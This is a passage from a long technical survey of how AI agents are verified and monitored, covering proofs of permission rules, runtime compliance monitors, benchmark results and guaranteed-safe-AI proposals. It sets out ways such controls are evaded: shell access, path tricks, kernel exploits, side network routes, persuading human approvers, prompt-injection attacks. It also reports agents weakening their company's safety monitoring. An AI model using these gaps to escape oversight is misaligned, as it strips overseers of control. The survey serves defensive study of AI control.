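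For R2 to hold, the code that hands over the agent's actions only has to deliver some well-formed action, even if it isn't the one the agent chose. If the code misreads "pay 114" as "pay 115", the company may not want that payment, but R2 still holds because the proof already covers an agent that chooses to pay 115.

The theorem also applies to a description of the program in which steps happen one at a time. It does not cover timing, hardware faults or concurrency, so two simultaneous payments could still both go through on one approval. Moon and Varshney compare these gaps to the way the 2009 proof of the operating-system kernel seL4 leaves out hardware faults.

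### Narrow interfaces and command shells

The oracle may put any values in the invoice number, amount and account fields of a payment order. If the rule checks only the invoice number, an agent with a valid approval for invoice 114 can send ten times the right amount to an account of its choice.

The company could extend the rule so that all three fields must agree with the approval. Or it could remove two of the fields, so that the agent can only order "pay 114" and the software takes the amount and account from the approved record. The agent then cannot express a wrong amount. Moon and Varshney favour such designs, which they call "foreclosure at the vocabulary level".

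A general command shell, by contrast, has a single action, "run this command", but the command can be any text, including a script the agent has just written. Proving R2 would require a model of the shell and of every program it can start. By Rice's theorem, there is also no general method for deciding whether such a script will ever make a payment.

The theorem would remain true if PocketFlow's list of approved tools included a shell. The agent would still call only approved tools, but one of them could do almost anything. Moon and Varshney write that the guarantee "collapses" onto the shell. Any remaining protection would come from the shell's sandbox, which might, for instance, have no bank credentials.

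This is a serious restriction, because a shell is much of what makes a coding agent useful. Sistla and colleagues keep the shell and check the effects of its commands at the operating system level instead. They have a machine-checked proof for the policy engine, but they tested the isolation layer by fuzzing, or running it on large numbers of generated inputs. The isolation layer, which has to handle arbitrary commands, therefore has weaker support than the policy engine, which makes the decision.

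### Complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of complete mediation in 1975, as *Where the check lives* (2026) recounts. Moon and Varshney call their version "effect exclusivity", but their Dafny proof does not support it.

This assumption can easily fail. Alcides Fonseca built Fronteira, a firewall that applies rules to the tool calls an agent makes through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. In *The layer the agent cannot reach*, a blog post from October 2026, Fonseca concludes that the firewall is "useless for day-to-day security", because the software that runs popular agents also opens files, browses the internet and calls services directly. A proof that Fronteira applies its rules correctly would not have helped. PocketFlow has a similar gap, since developers write its nodes in ordinary Python and the theorem doesn't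 cover direct network calls from a node.

Closing every unofficial route is hard, so it is usually better to make those routes useless. If only the payment program holds the bank credentials, and the bank rejects orders without them, an agent that finds another network connection cannot use it to make a payment. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a system for running agents in sandboxes, uses this approach. A separate supervisor keeps the real credentials outside the sandbox and adds them only to requests that pass its checks.

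The verifier, like the bank account, must be outside the permissions of the agent it checks. One piece of evidence is OpenAI's October 2026 report that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring.

An event in the model can also misrepresent the effect it stands for. The PocketFlow proof requires the text of a file's path to start with the name of the workspace folder. On Linux, the path "/work/../salaries" starts with "/work" but leads to a folder outside it. The guarantee therefore holds only if some code resolves such paths before the check or a sandbox blocks the access.

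An agent could also bypass the proof by exploiting a fault in the operating system. If it used a flaw like Copy Fail to gain extra privileges, it could write "approved" into the payments table itself. The theorem would still be true of the program's own steps, but the table would no longer reflect the manager's decisions. Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox underneath the verified program to limit the damage. This helps less if the sandbox depends on the same kernel, because one flaw may defeat both. NVIDIA (2026) offers a further layer for OpenShell, in which separate networking hardware monitors the agents and can quarantine them.

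Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike one that depends on alignment, does not weaken as AI models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every sequence of actions. It is less convincing for the deployed system, because a more capable agent is more likely to find a gap such as a forgotten network route. Complete mediation therefore has to hold up against the more capable agents the company will run in the future.

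Even perfect mediation doesn't prevent harm through permitted actions. If a supplier sends a fraudulent invoice and the manager approves it, paying it satisfies R2. The manager may have approved it because the agent described it misleadingly. The proof guarantees only that the manager clicked to approve the invoice, not that the description shown with it was accurate.

### Checking a change in permissions

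Containment verification takes the policy as given, but an agent's permissions change as it works. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how this happens in OpenShell. When the supervisor blocks a request, the agent can draft a new rule, for example one that lets a single program write to the documentation folder of one GitHub repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves or rejects the draft, and an approved rule takes effect without a restart. The feature is off by default.

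With many agents, developers may receive more of these drafts than they can review carefully. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, takes up this problem and explains OpenShell's policy prover, which turns policies into logical formulas. Z3, a widely used solver, then searches for values that make a formula true. The prover compares a proposed policy with a boundary set by the organisation, by way of this question:

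Is there an action x such that the new policy permits x and the boundary does not?

If no such action exists, the new policy stays within the boundary. Otherwise, the solver gives an example, such as a write request to the bank, which the developer can inspect instead of comparing two long policies. The same method can check whether the change widens access at all, by comparing the new policy with the current one rather than the boundary.

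Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about policies, because a policy can be much simpler than a program. Raman (2026), in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, gives this as a reason for adopting Cedar, a language in which policy comparison is decidable (an algorithm can always determine the result). Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes a similar use of the Z3 solver for conditions written in its Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes all existing tests but fails on other inputs.

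NVIDIA's prover shows that the permissions in a policy, as modelled, stay within a boundary. It does not show that the supervisor's code enforces the policy, that the sandbox has no other exit, or that the boundary is sensible. Moon and Varshney's containment verification does prove enforcement, but only for one fixed policy.

Comparing permissions is also too coarse for R1 and R2, because both depend on earlier events in the trace. Raman lists temporal policies, which could express such rules, among future features.

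When agents can propose rules, they may persuade the developer who approves the rules, so NVIDIA's further claim that model output cannot influence enforcement is only partly true. In its documentation, NVIDIA tells developers to judge the exact rule and treat the agent's reasons as supporting context.

### Checking what a skill can do

Agents can also acquire new abilities from "skills", which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that a language model reads and follows. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, sets out a way to prove that a skill uses only the capabilities it declares, such as reading files or connecting to the network. The method combines three checks:

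- A static analysis reads each script without running it and computes a set of effects that includes everything the script could do. If a script generates and runs new code, the analysis assumes that any effect is possible, and the skill fails.
- A typed dispatcher, the code that passes on the language model's tool calls, rejects any call that needs an undeclared capability.
- A bounded search looks through all sessions up to a certain length for one in which the outside world changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log.

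The first two checks depend on each other. The dispatcher treats the language model as an arbitrary source of calls, much as Moon and Varshney do. It cannot control what a script does after a permitted call starts it, so the analysis of the scripts covers that case.

Metere's main theorem is that a skill that passes all three checks never exceeds its declared capabilities, provided that a further check compares the log with actual changes while the skill runs. The theorem is too strong as stated, because Metere's definition counts every capability that appears in the trace, even in a refused call, and a dispatcher cannot stop a language model from generating a call for an undeclared capability. The argument supports a weaker but more useful conclusion, that no undeclared capability takes effect.

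The released software also falls short of the theory. The theorem assumes an analysis that never misses an effect, but the software scans scripts for known patterns and could miss an effect written in an unfamiliar way. Its bounded search tries every sequence of calls, which means about 214 million (11^8) sequences for ten declared capabilities and eight calls. Metere puts the typical interval between the further runtime checks at about 100 calls, which would mean more than 10^104 sequences. Metere expects a solver such as Z3 to handle this without listing every sequence, and it might, but the released search doesn't work that way. The software passes all 53 of its tests, which is evidence that its parts behave as designed in those cases, but the tests don't resolve either problem.

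Metere names three kinds of harm that the proof does not rule out. The language model can reveal confidential information in an ordinary message to the user, which requires no capability. Someone can change a file after the software approves an action but before it carries the action out. An attacker can pressure or trick a person into approving a call. The proof also relies on the analyser, the type checker and the solver, and Metere's remedy is to record their exact versions so that others can audit or replace them.

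Metere also calculates a limit on how much a hostile language model can leak in one tool call. With D declared capabilities, the limit is log₂(D + 1) bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten capabilities. But this counts only the information conveyed by which capability the call uses. If the skill may send mail, one permitted call can send the entire salary file in the message body.

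## How well do runtime checks work on language-model agents?

A proof about a monitor assumes that the monitor receives a correct description of each action. With a language-model agent, some component first has to work out from free text whether an email is marketing, or whether a tool call contains someone's date of birth. Tests on real agents show how much monitoring depends on this step, how much legitimate work a monitor blocks, and how long its checks take.

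### A monitor for data-protection rules

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, built a monitor called C-Trace for four rules from the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law:

- Consent: the agent may use personal data for a purpose such as marketing only after the person has agreed to that purpose.
- Purpose: the agent may use data only for purposes that the company has declared.
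- Necessity: a tool call may carry only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- Erasure: once a person has asked for deletion, the agent may not disclose that person's details again.

C-Trace sits between the agent's loop and the language model and tools it calls. It labels each message or tool call with the kinds of data it contains, looks up the purpose in the company's policy, and checks the four rules against the trace so far. It then forwards the message or call, blocks it, or removes the offending data and checks again. A user's claim to have consented doesn't change the outcome, because only the application's consent mechanism can add a consent event to the trace.

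C-Trace keeps two traces. It checks each new event against the accepted trace, which contains only the events it allowed. The audit trace also contains the blocked attempts, with the reason for each. Keeping blocked attempts out of the accepted trace avoids the problem Ferrando described, in which one blocked attempt makes every later action look like a breach.

Kahani and colleagues tested four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline service desk, an assistant for clinical records and one that signs up new bank customers. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with instructions to carry out requests without refusing, so that any protection came from the monitor. Each agent went through 100 attack dialogues per rule. Half were machine-generated variations on a few seed requests, and half began with prompts from published attack collections. Each agent also went through 100 legitimate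 dialogues, including 50 in which the user volunteered sensitive data.

A separate test decided whether each attack had succeeded. It reads the accepted trace and the policy but does not call the monitor's rules. For consent, it looks for a marketing action with no earlier consent. A bug in the monitor's code therefore cannot hide the violations it causes. Here are the attack dialogues that ended in a violation, out of 400 for each rule:

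| Rule | No monitor | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 318 | 311 | 0 |
| Purpose | 239 | 220 | 0 |
| Necessity | 306 | 70 | 0 |
| Erasure | 170 | 163 | 0 |

Presidio is a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in single messages. It helps detect unnecessary data, but a single marketing email doesn't show whether the recipient agreed to receive it. C-Trace raised no alarms on the legitimate dialogues, and Presidio raised alarms on at most 2% of them. A cruder keyword filter blocked nearly all of the bank agent's legitimate work, because signing up a customer requires identity numbers and dates of birth.

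The zeros in the last column are less impressive than they look because the success test checks almost the same condition as the monitor's rule, so the two should agree when every label is correct. The test also can't show that the rule is the right reading of the law, so Kahani and colleagues had a language model judge 251 of the violations from the text of the GDPR. Its judgments matched the success test on 88% of them, but on only 71% of those about consent.

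When Kahani and colleagues deleted 10% of the data labels at random, the monitor missed up to 12% of the violations of a given rule, depending on the agent. Deleting half the labels raised this to as much as 60%. Adding wrong labels at a 10% rate caused false alarms in up to 16% of legitimate dialogues. These figures are probably a better guide to real use than the zeros obtained with intact labels, but real classifiers don't fail at random. For example, a classifier that doesn't recognise addresses in some language will miss them every time.

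Evaluating the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. However, the labels came from simple pattern matching, and a more accurate classifier would probably take much longer than the rules.

### Rules written by people and by models

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. Each rule names an event, a condition, and a response such as stopping the agent or asking a person. On a household-robot benchmark, agents without the rules carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category. With the rules, they carried out none in any of the ten categories, and success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system with rules obeyed traffic law in every run of eight scenarios. Checking the conditions took one to three milliseconds for the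 robot and code agents, whose runs lasted 10 to 25 seconds.

The results for an agent that writes and runs code are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that their rules intercepted over 90% of unsafe programs, but their counts by category add up to 333 flagged programs out of 422, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the programs turned out not to contain the flaw in question. Without those categories, the figure is 91%. Wang and colleagues also judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless on inspection and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false.

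The researchers wrote these rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, and a company will rarely have such a complete list. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 87% of risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. Some of o1's rules were too narrow and protected only the configuration files in its examples. Another rule banned the robot from pouring any liquid, even to water plants.

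*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof to model-written rules. A language model turns a request such as "no mail to outside addresses" into a short Python function and a set of formal conditions that the function must meet. A program verifier then tries to prove that it meets them. While the agent runs, another language-model call extracts the function's inputs, such as the list of recipients, from the agent's text. The proof does not cover that extraction or show that the formal conditions capture the original request.

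Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on agents in ten settings, including finance and commerce, with attacks through the user's prompt, outside content, the agent's memory and hidden triggers. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on average between 50% and 64% of the time, depending on which of four language models the agent used. VeriGuard reduced this to zero, but so did having a language model judge whether each action complied with the policy. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added the formal proof. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that the proof itself stopped any attacks.

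VeriGuard's advantage was in legitimate work. Agents under attack completed 57% to 85% of their tasks with it, against 40% to 68% with the language-model judge. Much depends on what the monitor does after it detects a violation, as a comparison using Gemini 2.5 Flash shows:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
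| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Warn the agent and let it make a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
| Warn the agent and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

A warning helps the agent finish its work but doesn't enforce anything. Chen, Kang and Li (2025) encountered the same limit in *ShieldAgent*. Their monitor extracts rules from policy documents, uses language models and other tools to establish the relevant facts, then checks the rules. Because some extracted rules may be wrong, it gives each rule a learned weight instead of treating a single breach as decisive.

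On recorded runs of a web agent, ShieldAgent classified 90% to 92% of cases correctly and raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of safe ones. GPT-4o, prompted with a single question, classified 73% to 76% correctly. ShieldAgent did much worse in live use, where it checked each step and gave the agent feedback. On a code-hosting site, the share of completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 23% to 51%. The highest share on any of the six sites was 81%.

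ShieldAgent took more than 30 seconds per case, over ten thousand times as long as checking the conditions in *AgentSpec*. An office could accept that delay before a large payment, but not every time the agent reads a file.

### A probability instead of a verdict

Koohestani (2025) proposes *AgentGuard*, a monitor that estimates how likely an agent is to succeed or fail. A developer first defines a small set of states, such as "collecting information" and "trying a fix". AgentGuard counts how often each action leads from one state to another and uses these counts to build a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A probabilistic model checker then calculates quantities such as the probability of ever reaching the state "fixed", or the expected number of steps.

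Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes software bugs. If the expected number of steps is very high, the agent may be stuck in a loop, and the operator could then end the run. This was a proof of concept, and Koohestani did not measure how many failures it prevented.

The calculation is easy to follow in the office. Suppose the manager refuses 10% of approval requests. After a refusal, the agent asks again 80% of the time and tries to pay anyway 20% of the time. Let p be the probability that a request eventually leads to an attempted payment without approval. Then:

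p = 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.8p), so p ≈ 2.2%.

This could help the company decide how closely to supervise the agent. Unlike the automaton for R2, it doesn't determine whether the next payment has an approval.

The estimate also lags when the agent's behaviour changes, because it is based on past counts. Suppose the company switches to a new language model that tries to pay after 60% of refusals. The true probability rises to about 6.3%, but if the records hold 1,000 refusals from the old model and 100 from the new one, the combined estimate is only 2.6%. Discarding old records would correct this sooner but make the estimate noisier. Koohestani points to learning algorithms designed for changing behaviour, but they too need some data from after the change. An attacker can also cause such a change by sending the agent an invoice unlike any in the records.

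AgentGuard reports the highest probability of success, which in a Markov decision process usually means the probability if the agent always made the best choice. This number is an upper limit, though Koohestani treats it as a prediction of whether the agent will fix the bug. The highest probability of failure is a worst case, which is often what a safety monitor needs.

### What zero violations can mean

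Several of these monitors let no violations through in testing. A monitor with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of achieving this in 300 independent trials. At 95% confidence, such a result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1%, but it is compatible with any lower rate. An agent that faces 10,000 similar attacks a year could still suffer about 100 breaches.

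If a check has no failures in n independent trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%. C-Trace stopped all 1,033 violations that the agents committed without it, which would put the limit at about 0.3% if the trials were independent. But many of the attacks were rewordings of the same few requests, and another rewording adds much less information than a new kind of attack would.

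Even with unlimited trials, the count would not show why the attacks failed. Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, compared two pairs of defences on 360 attacks and 20 legitimate tasks. Without a defence, a third of the attacks succeeded. Both pairs reduced this to zero:

- Gate and sandbox: a gate refuses high-risk tools unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and a sandbox restricts the arguments, for example to listed recipients. All 20 legitimate tasks succeeded.
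- Prompt and filter: the system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content, and a filter looks for suspicious keywords. None of the 20 legitimate tasks succeeded.

With the gate in place, the model still proposed the harmful action in half of the attacks. The gate blocked it each time because the record held no confirmation and the model could not write one. With the prompt and filter, the model proposed the harmful action in 23% of attacks, but it mostly left the arguments blank, and no attack succeeded. That result depends on how one model reacts to one prompt.

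Yin then tried both pairs on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with 576 trials each. 25 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent, 11 against the prompt and filter, and three against the gate and sandbox. All three were password changes, which the gate missed because it checked the recipient of an action and a password change has no recipient. On AgentDojo's travel, workspace and messaging tasks, the gate and sandbox were not measurably better than no defence.

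The gate is therefore safer only in some cases. Its advantage is that people can work out what it covers by reading its rules, and they could have found the password gap that way before any attack. There is no comparable way to find out when a model will stop leaving the arguments blank.

AgentDojo includes a filter that limits which tools the agent can use, and this filter also had no breaches in 576 trials. Yin puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.7%, using a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n. But agents with this filter completed only 25% of their tasks, compared with 87% for undefended agents. Yin also found 11 harmful actions in the AgentDojo runs that the benchmark's scoring had missed, so a benchmark can also report zero breaches because its scoring failed to detect them.

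### Letting fixed code decide

Rules such as R2 are easy to apply because they concern a specific action. It is harder to write rules in advance for whether an agent has completed an arbitrary task correctly. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, use language models to work out what to check, but leave the verdict to ordinary code. The process goes like this:

1. A language model breaks the agent's account of its work down into separate claims.
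2. Another writes down the conditions for success. It receives the task and a description of the starting state but not the agent's account, so the agent cannot talk it into a lower standard.
3. A critic looks for situations in which every condition holds but the task has failed, or the reverse.
4. Further language-model calls propose a check for each condition, run it and review the evidence.
5. Fixed code combines the results into a verdict.

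The code returns "verified" only if every check succeeds with conclusive evidence. At least some of that evidence must come from the finished work; a log of the agent's own tool calls is not enough. If a check conclusively shows that the work breaks a mandatory condition, the code returns "refuted". A check that crashes never counts in the agent's favour.

In their first test, Sun and colleagues used the system to choose among five recorded attempts at each command-line task. On the 36 tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it ranked a passing attempt first 30 times, compared with 24 times when the same language model scored the attempts directly. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a tie for first place counted as a success if any of the tied attempts had passed, and the system's handful of possible verdicts will produce more ties than a fine-grained score.

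They also ran it alongside a working agent, which received the failed checks and could try again. The agent then solved 73 of 87 command-line tasks instead of 63, 11 of 12 mathematics problems instead of 8, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. It also took about ten times as long, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

In one case, the verifier rejected a program that had received full marks on the benchmark. The program was supposed to calculate a property of any small matrix. After trying 4,083 inputs, the verifier found one for which the program's answer violated a condition stated in the task. Anyone can confirm this by rerunning the program on that input, without having to trust a language model.

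An approval is harder to confirm because it depends on whether the language models produced the right checks. In two of the six tasks where the system ranked the attempts wrongly, it had approved a failing attempt, because its checks relied on files and settings the agent had left behind.

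## Can an agent prove that an action is safe before taking it?

A monitor can approve an action more easily if the agent has to submit a certificate with its request, which is a machine-checkable proof that the action is safe. Finding the proof is the hard part, and the agent does that. A small program called the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the agent is honest.

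### Proof-carrying code

Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, worked out this division of labour for programs from untrusted sources. Suppose an operating system is to run a stranger's machine code inside its own kernel, for speed. A digital signature would show who wrote the code, but Necula considered this weak protection, because even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. Proof-carrying code works like this instead:

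1. The operating system's designers publish a safety policy. It contains rules for operations such as reading memory, and conditions that must hold when the program starts and finishes.
2. The programmer writes the code and adds invariants, which are facts that hold each time a loop begins.
3. A simple procedure goes through the code and computes a logical formula, the verification condition. If the formula is provable, the program obeys the policy.
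4. The programmer finds a proof of the formula and attaches it to the code.
5. The operating system computes the formula again from the code it received and checks the proof against it. If the proof is valid, it can run the program any number of times without further checks.

Necula's main example is a hand-optimised routine that adds up the numbers in a list. In memory, an empty list is the value 0, and any other list is the address of its first cell. For each cell the routine reads, the formula requires a proof that the cell's address is readable. Under the policy, a list that isn't 0 is a readable address, so the proof relies on the routine's earlier test for an empty list. If someone deletes that test, the operating system computes a different formula, and the old proof is no longer valid. If an attacker changes the program in a way that leaves the proof valid, the changed program still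 obeys the policy.

The operating system has to trust its policy and the code that computes the formula and checks the proof, but not the programmer or the compiler. The proof shows only that the routine meets the policy. A routine that always returned zero would pass, because the policy's only requirement for the result is that it be an integer.

Necula also applied the method to network packet filters, which ran faster than filters made safe by other techniques. Each filter's proof had to be checked only once, which took one to three milliseconds. The main obstacle to wider use was finding proofs, which was slow and required expertise for most programs.

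### From programs to actions

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's actions. Each action has a precondition and a postcondition, written in Lean in a form that a computer can always evaluate. For paying invoice 114, the precondition could be that the invoice has an unused approval, and the postcondition that the approval is gone. The language model proposes the payment, and a small runtime then checks the precondition, makes the payment, checks the postcondition and issues a certificate. The certificates form a chain in which each step must start from the state where the last one ended.

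In this design, the runtime can evaluate both conditions itself, so the agent doesn't have to prove anything. The runtime is essentially a monitor that leaves a checkable record. The second check comes too late to stop a bad payment.

A proof from the agent is more useful when the condition concerns consequences that are hard to work out. For example, the company might require that a payment plan always leave it able to pay next month's wages. Whether a plan does so depends on what customers and suppliers do, so the proof needs a description of how they might behave.

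### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for such proofs, with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the outside world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. "Safety" is broader here than in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and covers any important requirement on behaviour.
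- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, by a proof or by a limit on the probability of failure.

Each part can be more or less rigorous:

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A black-box simulator trained on data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| Specification | A rule in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | A formal rule whose parts humans have all audited |
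| Verifier | A standard set of tests | A proof, or a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen. Where prediction is difficult, it should over-approximate, which means allowing for at least everything that could happen. For instance, a model can list the things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to prove that the specification holds for every item on the list.

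*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a British research programme, calls this kind of safeguard a "gatekeeper". Frontier AI models help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit both. Other AI models search for a proof that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit under every plausible starting condition. A formally verified checker confirms the proof before anyone deploys the system. In one sample specification, the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below 1 in 10,000.

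Dalrymple's workflow certifies an entire controller before it goes into service. A gatekeeper can also check actions one at a time while the agent runs, which makes each proof easier because it only has to cover a short period.

### What happens after a refusal

Refusing an action may not be enough. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state.

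The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program reorder the list through an interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items, and then check that the result is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if the fast program is hostile.

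In physical control, there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore rejects any command that might leave the system in a state the simple controller can't handle. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older 747's, can stabilise.

### A worked example

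A tank must never hold more than 100 units of water. An agent adds u units each minute, and unplanned inflow such as rain adds another w. According to the world model, w is at most 3. The fallback controller adds nothing and drains 3 units a minute.

At the start of each minute, the gatekeeper reads the level x and allows the agent's request only if x + u + 3 ≤ 100. Otherwise, the fallback runs for that minute. If the level starts at or below 100, it is at or below 100 at the end of every minute. The proof is by induction:

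1. Suppose the level x is at most 100 at the start of some minute. This is true of the first minute by assumption.
2. If the gatekeeper allows the request, the new level is x + u + w. Since w ≤ 3, this is at most x + u + 3, which the gatekeeper has already found to be at most 100.
3. If the fallback runs, the new level is x + w − 3, or 0 if the tank runs dry. Since w ≤ 3, this is no higher than x, so it is at most 100.
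4. Either way, the next minute also starts at or below 100, and the same argument applies to it.

The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, so it holds even if the agent is trying to flood the building. The proof depends on the fallback, because if the gatekeeper only refused requests, 3 units of rain would raise the level from 100 to 103.

Here is a possible run, in which the rain exceeds the model's limit in the last minute:

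| Minute | Level at start | Request | Gatekeeper's sum | Who acts | Unplanned inflow | Level at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 8 | 99 | Agent | 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 97 | 2 | 102 | Fallback | 3 | 97 |
| 3 | 97 | 0 | 100 | Agent | 3 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 5 | 108 | Fallback | 3 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 103 | Fallback | 4 | **101** |

The tank overflows in minute 5 even though the proof is valid. The proof shows that the level stays at or below 100 if unplanned inflow never exceeds 3, but the inflow was 4, so rechecking the proof would not have revealed the problem.

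The model also makes less obvious assumptions, including that the inflow is steady and the gauge is accurate. If 3 units arrived in the first second of a minute, a full tank would briefly hold almost 103. And if the gauge reads 95 when the true level is 99, the gatekeeper will allow a request for 2 units, and the level could reach 104.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and switching to the fallback if any appear. This would not have helped in minute 5, because the fallback was already running and relied on the same limit of 3. If the excess had begun at level 80, the level would have risen by 1 a minute under the fallback, giving someone 20 minutes to open another drain. A runtime monitor therefore needs a margin between the normal operating range and the limit.

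### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics of the framework, some of whom use formal verification in their own work, argue that the tank example is misleadingly simple. They say that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody can put enough of the world into symbols to cover the most serious AI threats. They point to the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to rule out faults inside the software but had no proof that the craft would land safely.

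DNA synthesis, one of the applications that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, is a harder case. A gatekeeper would check that a requested sequence carries an acceptably low risk of harm. The critics answer that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating the human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, especially simple cell.

Defenders of the framework reply that this objection confuses soundness with precision. They say the model could compare each protein the virus makes with each protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if no pair would let the virus in. It wouldn't need to predict how ill someone would become. Another defender suggests having a biosafety board draw up an approved list and a gatekeeper stop the machine from making anything else.

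The approved list is much more practical because it avoids the need for a world model. The board makes the difficult judgement about biology, and the proof only has to show that the machine follows the list. Like Necula's proofs, it would cover software, not consequences in the outside world.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI system is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to plan in it. But that level of accuracy may not be enough for a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper's model has to cover every plan that could do harm, while an attacker's only has to be right about one plan that works. People also have to be able to audit the gatekeeper's model.

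AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings don't prove that an action is safe either. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains that such a system may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions. But a safety argument needs to establish what happens when visibility itself or the sensors get worse, and under which assumptions the answer holds. Those assumptions are usually unstated in current models.

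The method's defenders consider natural language too open for it and recommend it for power grids, supply chains and software. One critic objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but about the need for guarantees on advanced AI in general when asked why it matters. This is a fair complaint about some of the advocacy. The office agent reads and writes mail all day, so by the defenders' own standard, the method is unsuitable for most of its work.

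The tank's guarantee is conditional, so measuring the rainfall is a sensible way to check whether the condition still holds. The same critic says that planning for runtime monitoring makes no sense if one really has a guarantee, but that is true only of unconditional guarantees.

### Does caution leave anything to do?

Designers can always make a world model safer by allowing for more possibilities, but each addition restricts the agent. If the tank's designers allow for 10 units of rain a minute, they need a drain of 10, and the agent can add nothing once the level passes 90. With the original drain of 3, they could not guarantee the limit, because in the worst case the tank fills up even with the agent switched off.

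The defenders' test for viruses has a similar drawback. They acknowledge that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which have to enter human cells to work.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem doesn't show how often anyone would want those permitted outputs, so blocking them could never inconvenience a user.

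How much useful work the agent can still do therefore depends on the domain. A critic asks what a cautious model of human psychology would look like. Suppose that, under the office's model, any message might persuade the manager to approve a fraudulent invoice. The gatekeeper would then have to block all the agent's messages to the manager, including requests for approval. A narrower model would need evidence about which messages are harmless, and nobody has a sound general theory of that. For a tank or a power grid, physical limits and years of measurements make useful bounds much easier to find.

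### Is a probability good enough?

The framework doesn't require certainty. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how likely a policy is to stay safe when the model used to prove its safety may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each step, and the steps are treated as independent, a policy proved safe relative to the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

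If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each minute that the rain exceeds 3 units, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 87% for a day and 36% for a week. The actual probability would usually be higher, because a brief surge is harmless when the tank's level is low. This calculation supports another of their suggestions, to certify a system for a limited period and then require a new certificate.

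However, the value of ε needs supporting evidence. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, a figure of 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 independent minutes, or three weeks, without excess rain. Three dry weeks in summer would be little evidence about November. The proof removes the need to test the agent's behaviour, but the world model still needs testing.

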